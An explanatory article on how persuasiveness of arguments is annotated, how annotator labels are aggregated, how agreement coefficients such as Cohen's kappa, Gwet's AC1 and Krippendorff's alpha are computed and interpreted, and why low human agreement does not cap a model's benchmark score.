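# Annotator agreement on persuasiveness and the limits it sets on benchmarks

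## How persuasiveness is turned into a label

In persuasiveness annotation, people read arguments or other short texts and record how convincing they find them. The practice belongs mainly to computational argumentation, the branch of language technology that uses computers to find, judge and write arguments. Researchers use these judgments to train programs that sort stronger contributions to a public consultation from weaker ones, to give feedback to writers, and to test large language models. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of the field, counted 103 datasets of this general kind. The person who judges is called an annotator or rater, the text or pair of texts is an item, and the recorded answer is a label.

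Annotators often disagree, but this alone does not show that their average answers, or the model rankings based on them, are unreliable. Two people may differ about an argument even if the average of twenty people's answers would be much the same with twenty new people. A ranking of language models may also stay stable when many of the judgements behind it conflict. Even if annotators agree and the averages and rankings are stable, the benchmark can still fail to measure persuasiveness.

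### One argument, four kinds of label

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected some 6,300 short arguments at IBM for *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*. One of them is roughly that selling violent video games to minors should be banned because children copy the media they consume and will become more violent unless someone keeps them away from violent games.

An annotator could grade this argument on a scale. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) used a five-point scale from very low to very high, with a "cannot judge" option, and asked for four grades per text: cogency (whether acceptable and relevant premises support the conclusion), effectiveness (whether the presentation persuades), reasonableness (whether the text helps to resolve the debate) and overall quality. An annotator might give the video-game argument 2 for cogency, since it offers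 no evidence that children copy what they see, and 4 for effectiveness, since it is brief and addresses a parent's worry. The weakness of the format is that people use scales differently, so one annotator's 4 may express the same opinion as another's 3.

Toledo and colleagues at IBM asked annotators to set aside their own opinion and answer yes or no to whether they would recommend the argument, as it stands, to a friend preparing a speech for the side it supports. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked the same question about 30,497 arguments. They explained that a numerical scale would add a second subjective element to an already subjective task. With a yes/no question, each annotator still has to decide how good an argument must be to deserve a yes. Toledo and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who said yes at least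 80 per cent of the time, but this excludes lenient annotators as well as those who click without reading.

Choosing between two arguments removes the need for a personal threshold. The IBM team paired the video-game argument with another for the same ban, which said that violent games are less fun, more harmful, and played in groups that shut out gentler children. Every annotator chose the first. The question asked which argument most people would have preferred, so an annotator who privately liked the second could still consistently pick the first. Labeling every pair also takes far more work than labeling single arguments, since a thousand arguments on one side of one topic make 499,500 possible pairs.

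When annotators only choose the more persuasive of two texts, their answers don't show whether the chosen text is persuasive in itself or how much the two differ. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, therefore asked annotators which text used more persuasive language and whether it used marginally, moderately or heavily more. They allowed no neutral answer because they wanted to know which way annotators leaned even when the difference was hard to judge.

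Judgements of single arguments often agree with choices between two arguments, but not always. Toledo and colleagues found that the argument with the higher share of yes answers also won the direct comparison in 75 per cent of pairs, and in 84.3 per cent of pairs where the shares differed by more than 0.5. Xu and Jurgens (2026) likewise describe ratings and pairwise preferences as related but distinct judgements in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement.

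The remaining method measures how the reader's view of the topic changes, rather than the reader's opinion of the argument. The AI company Anthropic used it in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. Someone who moved from 3 to 4 on the video-game ban would contribute a shift of +1. To check for drift from inattention or noise, the researchers also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found an average shift close to zero. This control is less effective at detecting a wish to please, because few people feel they ought to look open-minded about an indisputable fact, while participants may feel that way about a policy question, as Anthropic acknowledged.

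A control group deals with part of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared average opinion after a persuasive conversation with average opinion among people who had no such conversation. This comparison measures an average effect across the group, so no individual reader gets a label. Online forums provide a rougher record of changed minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used discussions in which the person who first posted an opinion states whether a reply changed it.

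### From several answers to one

Most datasets combine several answers per item into a single published value, the aggregated label. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If seven of ten annotators would recommend the video-game argument, the label is "yes", the same as if all ten would. An average keeps the margin, giving 0.7 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Toledo and colleagues averaged their annotators' answers. Anthropic averaged the shifts of three readers per argument, so shifts of 0, 0 and +1 give a label of 0.33.

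Some averages count certain people more than others. Gretz and colleagues gave each annotator a weight according to how well that person's answers matched other annotators' answers, and computed

score = (sum of the weights of those who said yes) ÷ (sum of the weights of everyone who answered).

Suppose the seven who said yes each have a weight of 0.1 and the three who said no each have a weight of 0.2. The score is then 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54, so a clear majority becomes nearly a tie. The researchers also tried MACE, a statistical model that assumes each item has a true label and estimates that label and each annotator's reliability together. MACE pushed most scores towards 0 or 1, while the weighted average spread them out.

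MACE and the weighted average ranked about a fifth of argument pairs in opposite orders. Gretz and colleagues had new judges compare 850 of those pairs directly. Excluding pairs that divided the judges, MACE's order matched their choice 55 per cent of the time. Where each method disagreed with the plain average, the judges favoured MACE in 61 per cent of pairs and the weighted average in 59 per cent. These margins are modest. The weighting also treats a person who departs from the rest as less trustworthy, which is sensible if that person was careless but not if they have different tastes. Xu and Jurgens likewise point out that models with a single hidden truth attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, whatever the item was like.

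Pairwise comparisons need a further step to give each argument a score. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) describes how Habernal and Gurevych did this. They joined 16,000 compared pairs into a network and ran PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them, to obtain scores for about 1,000 arguments.

Each of these rules discards information. Pauli and colleagues converted annotators' answers to numbers from −3 to 3 and averaged them. They noted that a mean near zero can reflect either two similar texts or a sharp split among annotators. For example, answers of 3, −3 and 1 have the same mean as answers of 1, −1 and 1. The difference is visible in the individual answers, but only 24 of the 103 datasets in the 2025 review included them.

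### How a benchmark uses the label

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with an answer key, and the aggregated labels become that key. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks for language models. In some tasks the model rates an argument as low, medium or high, and in others it picks the better of two arguments. One of these comparison tasks uses arguments from Gretz and colleagues, whose annotators gave yes-or-no answers about single arguments, so the model answers a different question from the one most of those annotators answered.

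ArgBench scores such tasks by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that match the key, and recall R is the share of items with that label in the key that the model labels correctly. If 60 of 100 arguments are "medium" and a model answers "medium" every time, it is right 60 per cent of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for "medium" and 0 for the other two labels, so its macro F1 is 0.25. Where the key is a continuous score, researchers usually report the correlation between the model's scores and the annotators'. If the key is made by majority vote and seven of ten people accept the video-game argument, a model that rejects it gets no credit for matching the other three.

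Other benchmarks test how well models persuade. Pauli and colleagues trained a scoring program on their averaged labels and used it to grade text rewritten by new language models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models by how much they changed people's political views in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Both projects measure "persuasiveness", but Pauli and colleagues graded a style of writing, while Chen and colleagues recorded people's resulting views.

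### Four concepts that share a name

In studies that use the term, convincingness is an annotator's opinion of how well an argument would persuade someone, usually compared with another argument. Argument quality is broader, covering logic and contribution to a debate as well as rhetorical force, and Toledo and colleagues treat convincingness as one of its main dimensions. What a quality label measures depends on the question annotators were asked. Gretz and colleagues had three experts grade 100 of their arguments on ten dimensions, and the arguments with the best and worst labels differed most in relevance to the issue and in effectiveness. Labels based on the question "Would you recommend this to a friend?" therefore seem to depend more on whether an argument is on topic and well put than on whether its reasoning is sound.

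Persuasive language is a feature of the text. Pauli and colleagues define it as a style that aims to influence the reader through rhetorical devices, whether or not it succeeds. A lurid headline, for example, can use many of these devices without convincing anyone. Attitude change is a change that a message causes in what its readers believe or intend, and only an experiment or some record of readers' views can show it.

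The same text could earn a low label for quality and a high one for attitude change without anyone making a mistake. Anthropic's researchers gave their models four different instructions for writing arguments, and the one that allowed invented facts and sources produced the arguments that changed readers' views the most. An expert grading cogency should mark an argument down for a fabricated statistic, because a cogent argument needs premises that deserve belief.

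### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or error. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation. The interviewees talked more about tiredness and shortcuts, such as scanning for keywords, than about cheating. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Some of those contradictions may reflect real indecision rather than inattention.

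People also differ in lasting ways. A parent and a keen video game player may read the argument about violent games with equal care and disagree about how persuasive it is, and they would still disagree next month.

Annotators can also disagree because the question is unclear. When asked which argument is "more convincing", one may choose the argument that moved them and another the one that would win a formal debate. The item itself can also be unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), following a scheme by Aroyo and Welty, gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Nobody can tell whether the text is hateful without knowing who wrote it.

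In a study by Lauscher and colleagues, three trained linguists scored the effectiveness of a forum post 1, 5 and 2. The post defended censorship with the remark that, if everyone repeated the Leader's beliefs, there would be no need for firing squads. The first linguist had missed the irony, while the second had seen it and thought it made the post stronger. This disagreement is hard to classify because it could come from a misreading, an ambiguous text or different tastes for irony. The researchers learned the reasons for the scores only by talking to the annotators.

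An agreement figure can't show why annotators disagreed. Suppose ten people split six to four over a pair of arguments. All ten might prefer the first on a careful reading, but several were skimming. Six might like plain arguments and four vivid ones. Or six might have taken "convincing" to mean "convincing to me" and four "convincing to a judge". The recorded answers and any statistic computed from them are the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Adding annotators tends to cancel out random slips, but it only measures a division of taste more exactly, and a badly worded question needs rewriting. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against taking low agreement as proof of poor data. Harvey and colleagues report that some managers respond to low agreement by rejecting annotators' work and refusing to pay for it.

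To separate the causes of disagreement, Harvey and colleagues recommend asking the same person again after an interval, because random slips, unlike settled preferences, should change between sittings. Repetition will not reveal an unclear question if each annotator sticks to one reading of it, so researchers may also have to vary the wording.

### Reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues apply the distinction between reliability and validity to annotation. A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, and valid if it is correct. A bathroom scale that shows three kilograms too much every morning is reliable but not valid. Agreement among annotators is evidence of reliability, but it does not establish validity, because annotators can agree perfectly when they all misread an instruction in the same way or share the same bad habit.

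It can be hard to tell whether annotators are judging persuasiveness or length. Toledo and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer of two arguments. It matched annotators' choices 76 per cent of the time on an older collection drawn from web debates, but only 55 per cent of the time on the team's own IBM pairs, which were chosen to be similar in length. Annotators of the older collection may have been rewarding length itself. But when they gave reasons, they mostly said they preferred the argument with more information, which longer arguments tend to have and which may well persuade. High agreement would be consistent with either explanation. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the labels, such as whether the longer arguments change more minds.

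## What agreement coefficients measure and how to read a low one

Suppose two annotators, Ruth and Omar, read the same 200 arguments and say whether they would recommend each one. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of arguments on which they give the same answer. With more than two annotators, researchers average this share over all pairs.

Percentage agreement is hard to interpret because some answers would match even if nobody read the arguments. Two people choosing at random, with equal odds for each option, would agree on half of yes/no questions and a fifth of questions with five grades. Agreement of 58 per cent is therefore poor for a yes/no question and fairly good for a five-point scale. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that zero per cent has no useful meaning, since people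 working independently would almost never disagree about everything. Chance-corrected coefficients address both problems by setting 0 at the agreement expected from chance and 1 at perfect agreement.

### Cohen's kappa, worked by hand

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa (κ) in 1960 for two annotators:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. C equals the product of the two annotators' shares of yes answers plus the product of their shares of no answers.

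Say Ruth and Omar each answer yes to 100 of the 200 arguments. They both say yes to 58 and no to another 58, and they differ on the other 84. Then A is 116 ÷ 200, or 0.58, and C is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50. Kappa is (0.58 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.16, so their agreement is 16 per cent of the way from chance to perfect.

When both annotators split their yes/no answers evenly, kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the proportion of items on which they agree. Choices between two arguments usually come close to this case if researchers randomise which argument appears first. Agreement of 75 per cent then gives a kappa of 0.50, and a kappa of 0.80 requires 90 per cent agreement. Readers used to percentages can easily mistake these lower numbers for a sign of bad data.

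Kappa also depends on whether the annotators use the labels equally often. Suppose Ruth becomes more lenient and says yes to 142 arguments, while Omar says yes to only 58, all of which Ruth accepts too. They still agree on 58 per cent, but C falls to 0.41 and kappa rises to 0.29. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the two annotators' answers before working out C, so it stays at 0.16. Hayes and Krippendorff consider the rise a fault in kappa, because a systematic difference between annotators makes data less reproducible. Their objection holds if the yes/no labels themselves matter. A researcher who only wants to rank the arguments may care less, because Ruth and Omar differ in how good an argument must be to get a yes, and their labels never rank two arguments in opposite orders.

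### When almost every answer is yes

Now suppose that Ruth and Omar each say yes to 180 of the 200 arguments. They both say yes to 165, both say no to 5, and disagree on the other 30. They agree on 85 per cent, but C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. Agreement is 27 percentage points higher than when their answers were evenly split, but kappa is almost the same.

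| | Evenly split answers | Mostly yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 58 | 165 |
| They differ | 84 | 30 |
| Both say no | 58 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 58% | 85% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| G-index | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

When one label dominates, chance alone would produce most of the matches, so each disagreement lowers the coefficient more. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a project in which trained students chose the dictionary sense of a word in each of many sentences. The students agreed 66 per cent of the time on the noun "color" and equally often on the verb "meet", but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.15 for "color" and 0.58 for "meet". Those figures imply that chance agreement was about 60 per cent for "color" and 19 per cent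 for "meet".

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters agree on 94.4 per cent of 125 cases but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet argues that pi and kappa overestimate chance agreement when one label is very common. His alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess only when unsure and that a guess is equally likely to be either label, so two raters match half the time when at least one is guessing. Gwet estimates how often at least one rater guesses as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. Half of that, 2p(1 − p), replaces C in the formula. For the mostly-yes arguments it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.82.

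Xie (2013) recommends AC1 over kappa for unordered labels. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suggests that kappa remains popular partly because common statistical software has lacked the alternatives. The G-index, an older option, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of available labels. Its weakness is that adding a "cannot judge" option would raise the mostly-yes result from 0.70 to about 0.78 even if nobody used it.

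AC1 is reliable only if its assumption about guessing holds. Two people who click yes on a random 90 per cent of the arguments without reading them will agree about 82 per cent of the time. That gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78, only slightly below Ruth and Omar's 0.82. Such annotators are a realistic worry for persuasiveness data, which is why Toledo and colleagues at IBM discarded people who said yes too often.

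Which statistic is better depends on how the labels will be used. The low kappa matters to someone who needs to find the weak arguments, because Omar rejects only 5 of the 20 arguments that Ruth rejects. Someone who wants to know how often a second annotator would repeat a label can use the 85 per cent agreement. Publishing the counts of matching and differing answers lets readers calculate either statistic.

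### More annotators and graded scales

Fleiss's kappa covers three or more annotators. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi. A is the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. C is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the answers.

If seven of ten annotators accept an argument and three reject it, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree on yes and 3 agree on no. That is 53 per cent agreement, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. If every argument in a dataset split the annotators seven to three, with the majority in favour of half the arguments and against the other half, Fleiss's kappa would be 0.07. Kappa can therefore be near zero even when every item has a clear majority, and the reliability of the majority label needs to be calculated separately.

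Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels given to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and differ on four, so observed disagreement is 0.4. The 20 labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095, although the observers agreed on 60 per cent of the items.

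Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which makes it convenient for crowdsourcing, where each person labels only some of the items. It also lets researchers choose what counts as a large disagreement by means of a distance function:

- For nominal labels, which have no order, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't.
- For interval labels, where each step on the scale has the same size, the distance is the squared difference between the two scores.
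- For ordinal labels, which have an order but no fixed step size, the distance depends on how many of the dataset's labels lie between the two grades. It is the square of that number, counting half of the labels at each end.

Three linguists scored the forum post about the Leader and the firing squads 1, 5 and 2 for effectiveness. With nominal distances, each pair of scores disagrees by 1. With interval distances, the disagreement is the square of the difference, which is 16 for the scores 1 and 5, 9 for 5 and 2, and 1 for 1 and 2.

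The choice can change the result a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers read 40 newspaper articles and rate an election challenger's chances from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha was 0.48 when they treated the ratings as nominal and 0.76 when they treated them as ordinal, because most disagreements were by only one step. For a persuasiveness scale, ordinal distances are usually the easiest to defend, since nobody has shown that the steps from "low" to "medium" and from "medium" to "high" are equal.

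For numerical scores, many researchers report the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. In its simplest form it is

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance within items)

One version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much the arguments differ from one another with how much annotators differ about the same argument. It measures both as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With two annotators and interval distances, alpha equals this version, according to Hayes and Krippendorff. Some other versions ignore it when one annotator always scores higher than another, and some describe the average of several annotators' scores, which gives a higher value. An "ICC = 0.7" reported without the version could therefore mean quite different things.

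### When the arguments are equally good

The ICC formula shows why a low coefficient may reflect similar arguments more than inconsistent annotators. If the variance between arguments and the variance within them are both 1, the ICC is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50. If removing the best and worst arguments cuts the variance between arguments to 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.20, although the annotators are exactly as consistent as before. Alpha also falls, because labels for different arguments now differ little more than labels for the same argument. At the extreme, Krippendorff notes, alpha is 0 if observers cannot tell the items apart, just as it is if they label at random.

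Pairwise choices behave similarly. Suppose each pair in a set has a clear favourite, which each annotator picks 80 per cent of the time. Two annotators will agree on 68 per cent of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.36. If the researchers replace half of the pairs with evenly matched ones, where annotators are equally likely to pick either option, agreement falls to 59 per cent and kappa to 0.18.

Coefficients from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. Even with the same annotators and instructions, a collection that mixes one-line insults with careful essays will tend to produce a higher alpha than one in which an editor has approved every argument. The lower alpha may still come from the more useful task, distinguishing good arguments from slightly better ones.

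A few unusual items can also change alpha a lot. In *Benchmark Evaluation for Tasks with Highly Subjective Crowdsourced Annotations* (2022), crowd workers judged whether one sentence from a US election debate supported another, attacked it or did neither. The workers agreed fully on 58 per cent of the sentence pairs, and alpha was 0.43. When the researchers removed 103 test questions, full agreement barely changed, at 59 per cent, but alpha fell to 0.24. The test questions were under 3 per cent of the items but had over a quarter of the labels, and alpha gives more weight to items with more labels. Agreement on them was also probably much higher than on the rest, because their answers were fixed in advance and workers who missed too many had to leave the task.

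### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient with the verbal scale that Landis and Koch (1977) published in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On this scale, values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Lindahl (2022), in *Do machines dream of artificial agreement?*, reports that researchers in argument mining, the automatic identification of arguments in text, usually use this scale.

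Landis and Koch called the bands "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one medical example, in which a neurologist from Winnipeg and another from New Orleans sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The two neurologists agreed on 43 per cent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 per cent of the New Orleans patients. The kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, both in the "fair" band, even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients. The label also depends on the coefficient. Ruth and Omar, who mostly answered yes, have "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

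Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, in which trained coders sort material such as newspaper articles and broadcasts into categories. His 1980 textbook, *Content Analysis*, accepts variables with a reliability above 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Later editions give the lower limit as 0.667. Both limits are working standards rather than calculated values. A standard is needed because coding errors can hide real relationships or lead to false conclusions.

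Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum acceptable alpha depends on the needs of each research problem. In their newspaper example, alpha was 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95 per cent chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1 per cent chance that it was below 0.70, so the same ratings would fail a minimum of 0.80 but easily pass one of 0.70.

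These standards probably don't suit opinions. In Krippendorff's account in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, coders should be interchangeable and rely on the same written instructions, and disagreement points to a defect such as unclear instructions, poorly matched coders or an unusual prejudice. That makes sense when coders judge whether an article mentions a tax increase. But when they report whether an argument convinced them, two coders can give different answers that are both correct, and better instructions should not make them agree.

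A strict standard is still reasonable when researchers treat one person's opinion as a fact about the text. A dataset that lists argument A as "more convincing" than argument B, based on one annotator's judgement, implies that other people would agree. With a kappa of 0.16 and evenly split labels, a second annotator would reverse 42 per cent of those entries. The thresholds matter less for a dataset that publishes the share of readers who preferred each argument, because disagreement is part of what it reports.

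### Modelling the annotators instead

In *Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation* (1997), Rebecca Passonneau recommended kappa for collections of labelled text over scores that don't correct for chance agreement, which can be misleadingly high. By 2014, she and Bob Carpenter argued that a high chance-corrected coefficient is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

A high coefficient is not sufficient for accurate labels because annotators can share a mistake, and it is not necessary because accurate annotators can get a low coefficient when one label is very common. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of two annotators who are each right 90 per cent of the time about a label that applies to 95 per cent of items, and report a coefficient of −0.05. However, they treat 90 per cent accuracy as 90 per cent agreement. If the annotators' errors are independent,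 they will agree on 82 per cent of items, and Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.25. That is still low for such accurate annotators, so the corrected example still supports the argument.

They also object that a coefficient, as a single number for a whole dataset, doesn't show which labels are doubtful or which annotators are more accurate. They recommend a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining patient histories taken by several doctors. Like MACE, it assumes one true label per item. It uses the annotators' answers to estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each answer to items with a given true label. It then calculates the probability of every possible label for every item.

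One of Passonneau and Carpenter's numerical examples is easy to restate in terms of arguments. Suppose 20 per cent of arguments are strong. The annotators call arguments "strong" at these rates:

| Annotator | When the argument is strong | When the argument is weak | Answer for this argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Strong |
| B | 65% | 30% | Strong |
| C | 90% | 20% | Weak |

The majority says "strong". To weigh the two possibilities, the model multiplies the frequency of each type by the probability of the three answers:

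- Strong: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Weak: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the argument is strong is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 per cent. The majority is probably wrong because strong arguments are rare, A and B often overrate weak ones, and C rarely misses a strong one.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested this approach on 45 words from the project on dictionary senses. The trained students' alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the words. The researchers then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from untrained online workers and applied the model. For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned labels with a probability above 0.99 to about 80 per cent or more of the sentences. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

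That confidence depends on the assumption that each sentence has one correct label. The assumption is plausible for the meaning of "date" in a sentence, but much less so for the persuasiveness of an argument. Suppose 100 people split 60 to 40 over which of two arguments is more convincing, and the model assumes that each person is right 60 per cent of the time. If it starts with even odds, it will give the majority's choice a probability above 0.999, although the other 40 people may simply have different tastes. The model's output is a good estimate of what most annotators prefer, but a probability near 1 doesn't mean that nearly all of them agree.

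Much of the argument for modelling still applies when the labels are opinions, because a record of who gave which label lets researchers look for careless annotators, unusually strict ones and groups with different preferences.

### What a coefficient is still good for

A coefficient remains useful for testing annotation instructions. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises having at least two experts label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles independently, calculating Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa, and discussing the disagreements to find unclear definitions. Krippendorff warns that agreement reached through discussion no longer shows whether others could reproduce the labels. After revising the instructions, researchers should therefore measure agreement again with new annotators who have seen only the written version.

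Coefficients are also informative when compared on the same items. If 200 arguments get an alpha of 0.15 with the question "Which convinced you?" and 0.35 with "Which would convince most people?", the range of quality among the arguments cannot explain the difference. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) warns that uncorrected percentages can make comparisons between tasks unfair. Correcting for chance helps when the number or frequency of labels differs, but not when one set of arguments is more uniform than the other.

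To interpret a published coefficient, a reader needs to know the percentage agreement, how often annotators used each label, how many people labelled each item and, for alpha, the distance function. A confidence interval also matters, particularly when the coefficient comes from a small part of the dataset. In the dictionary project, it came from about 100 of the 1,000 sentences for each word. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that researchers rarely ask whether such a subset resembles the rest.

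## Whether annotator agreement limits a model's score

Researchers who report low agreement often add that no model could score higher than the agreement rate. By this reasoning, if two people give the same answer for only 58 per cent of arguments, a program cannot match a person more often than that. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched language technology research for the origin of this claim. They quote six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, and none cites any evidence. A professional literature search service found no source either.

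The six statements differ in strength. Resnik and Lin wrote that human agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance", which is close to the truth, because noisy labels make it harder to tell how good a model is. Others called agreement an upper bound on a system's score. This stronger claim is false, as an example with just one pair of arguments shows.

### A counterexample

Suppose 70 per cent of people find argument A more convincing than argument B. Two people chosen at random both pick A 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick B 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58 per cent of the time. But a model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time.

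If the share who prefer A is p, then

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

best model's agreement with one person = max(p, 1 − p)

A model that always picks the popular choice agrees with a random person at least as often as two random people agree with each other. If a share p of people choose one of the two options, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by p and 1 − p themselves, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two, which is the model's rate of agreement. The two rates are equal only when people split evenly or all agree. Otherwise the model does better, because either of two people may pick the less popular option.

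The model does better still when the label is a majority vote. Three people produce a majority for A if all three choose it (0.343) or exactly two do (0.441), which adds up to 78 per cent. The same calculation for larger panels gives these results:

| Label to match | A person outside the panel | A model that always picks A |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 58% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 61% | 78% |
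| Majority of five | 63% | 84% |
| Majority of seven | 65% | 87% |

In a dataset where annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair and the more popular argument comes first half the time, kappa is 0.16 between two annotators, 0.40 between the model and one annotator, and 0.75 between the model and the majority vote of seven annotators.

Real datasets contain both lopsided and close pairs. The inequality holds for each pair, so it also holds for the average, but the size of the model's advantage depends on the mixture. Suppose everyone agrees about 16 per cent of the pairs and people split evenly over the rest. Two people again agree 58 per cent of the time (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5). This time the best model also scores 58 per cent, whether it is matching one person or a majority of seven, because nobody can predict the outcome of an even split. An agreement rate of 58 per cent therefore doesn't determine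 the ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Researchers need several labels per pair to tell the two datasets apart.

The supposed limit does apply to a model that imitates the variety of human answers. If 70 per cent of people pick A and the model picks A at random 70 per cent of the time, it will match a given person 58 per cent of the time on average, the same rate at which two people match each other.

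All of these figures are averages over the answers people might give, and they apply only to a model that has not seen the answer key. A published key records only one outcome of each vote, and a model that had memorised it could score 100 per cent.

### Evidence from published systems and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen also asked the search service for published systems that had scored above human agreement. It found six papers describing 20 such systems. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in courtroom testimony and spotting misplaced stress in French speakers' German. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

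The search was for counterexamples, so it can't show how common they are. The systems in the study that did not beat human agreement had a median score of 0.587, against a median agreement of 0.765. Most systems scored too low to test the supposed ceiling, which may explain why it seemed plausible.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test when a model's score can exceed the agreement between annotators. In the first simulation, each item had a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In a persuasiveness task, x might stand for the strength of an argument. Two simulated annotators each said yes with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50 per cent when x is 0 and 73 per cent when x is 1. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100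 test items. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on the training labels and compared its answers with each annotator's.

Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. Under these rules, no classifier could average much more than 0.35, so the model had learned nearly all it could. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation also applies to one person who labels everything twice. A single annotator's consistency therefore doesn't limit a model's score either.

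The same simulation shows a weakness in Boguslav and Cohen's evidence. The annotators' F1 score against each other was 0.58, but their kappa was only 0.16, because F1 does not correct for chance. A system that agreed with one annotator only as well as another annotator did would therefore seem to beat human agreement if its F1 were compared with the kappa. Boguslav and Cohen mostly compare systems' F1 scores with agreement figures that may be kappas. They justify this on the grounds that chance agreement is close to zero when annotators mark phrases in a long text, which makes the two measures nearly equal. This is true of medical terms in clinical notes, but not of a yes/no question such as whether a witness is lying. Some of their 20 counterexamples may therefore disappear if systems and annotators are compared on the same measure. Richie and colleagues did use the same measure for both,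 and the model still scored higher.

Their second experiment made the task harder for the model in several ways:

- The two annotators could differ in how readily they said yes, like the lenient Ruth and the strict Omar.
- Annotators could be more consistent, so that kappa between them rose to 0.6 or 0.7.
- Annotators could respond to a second feature of each item that the researchers withheld from the model.
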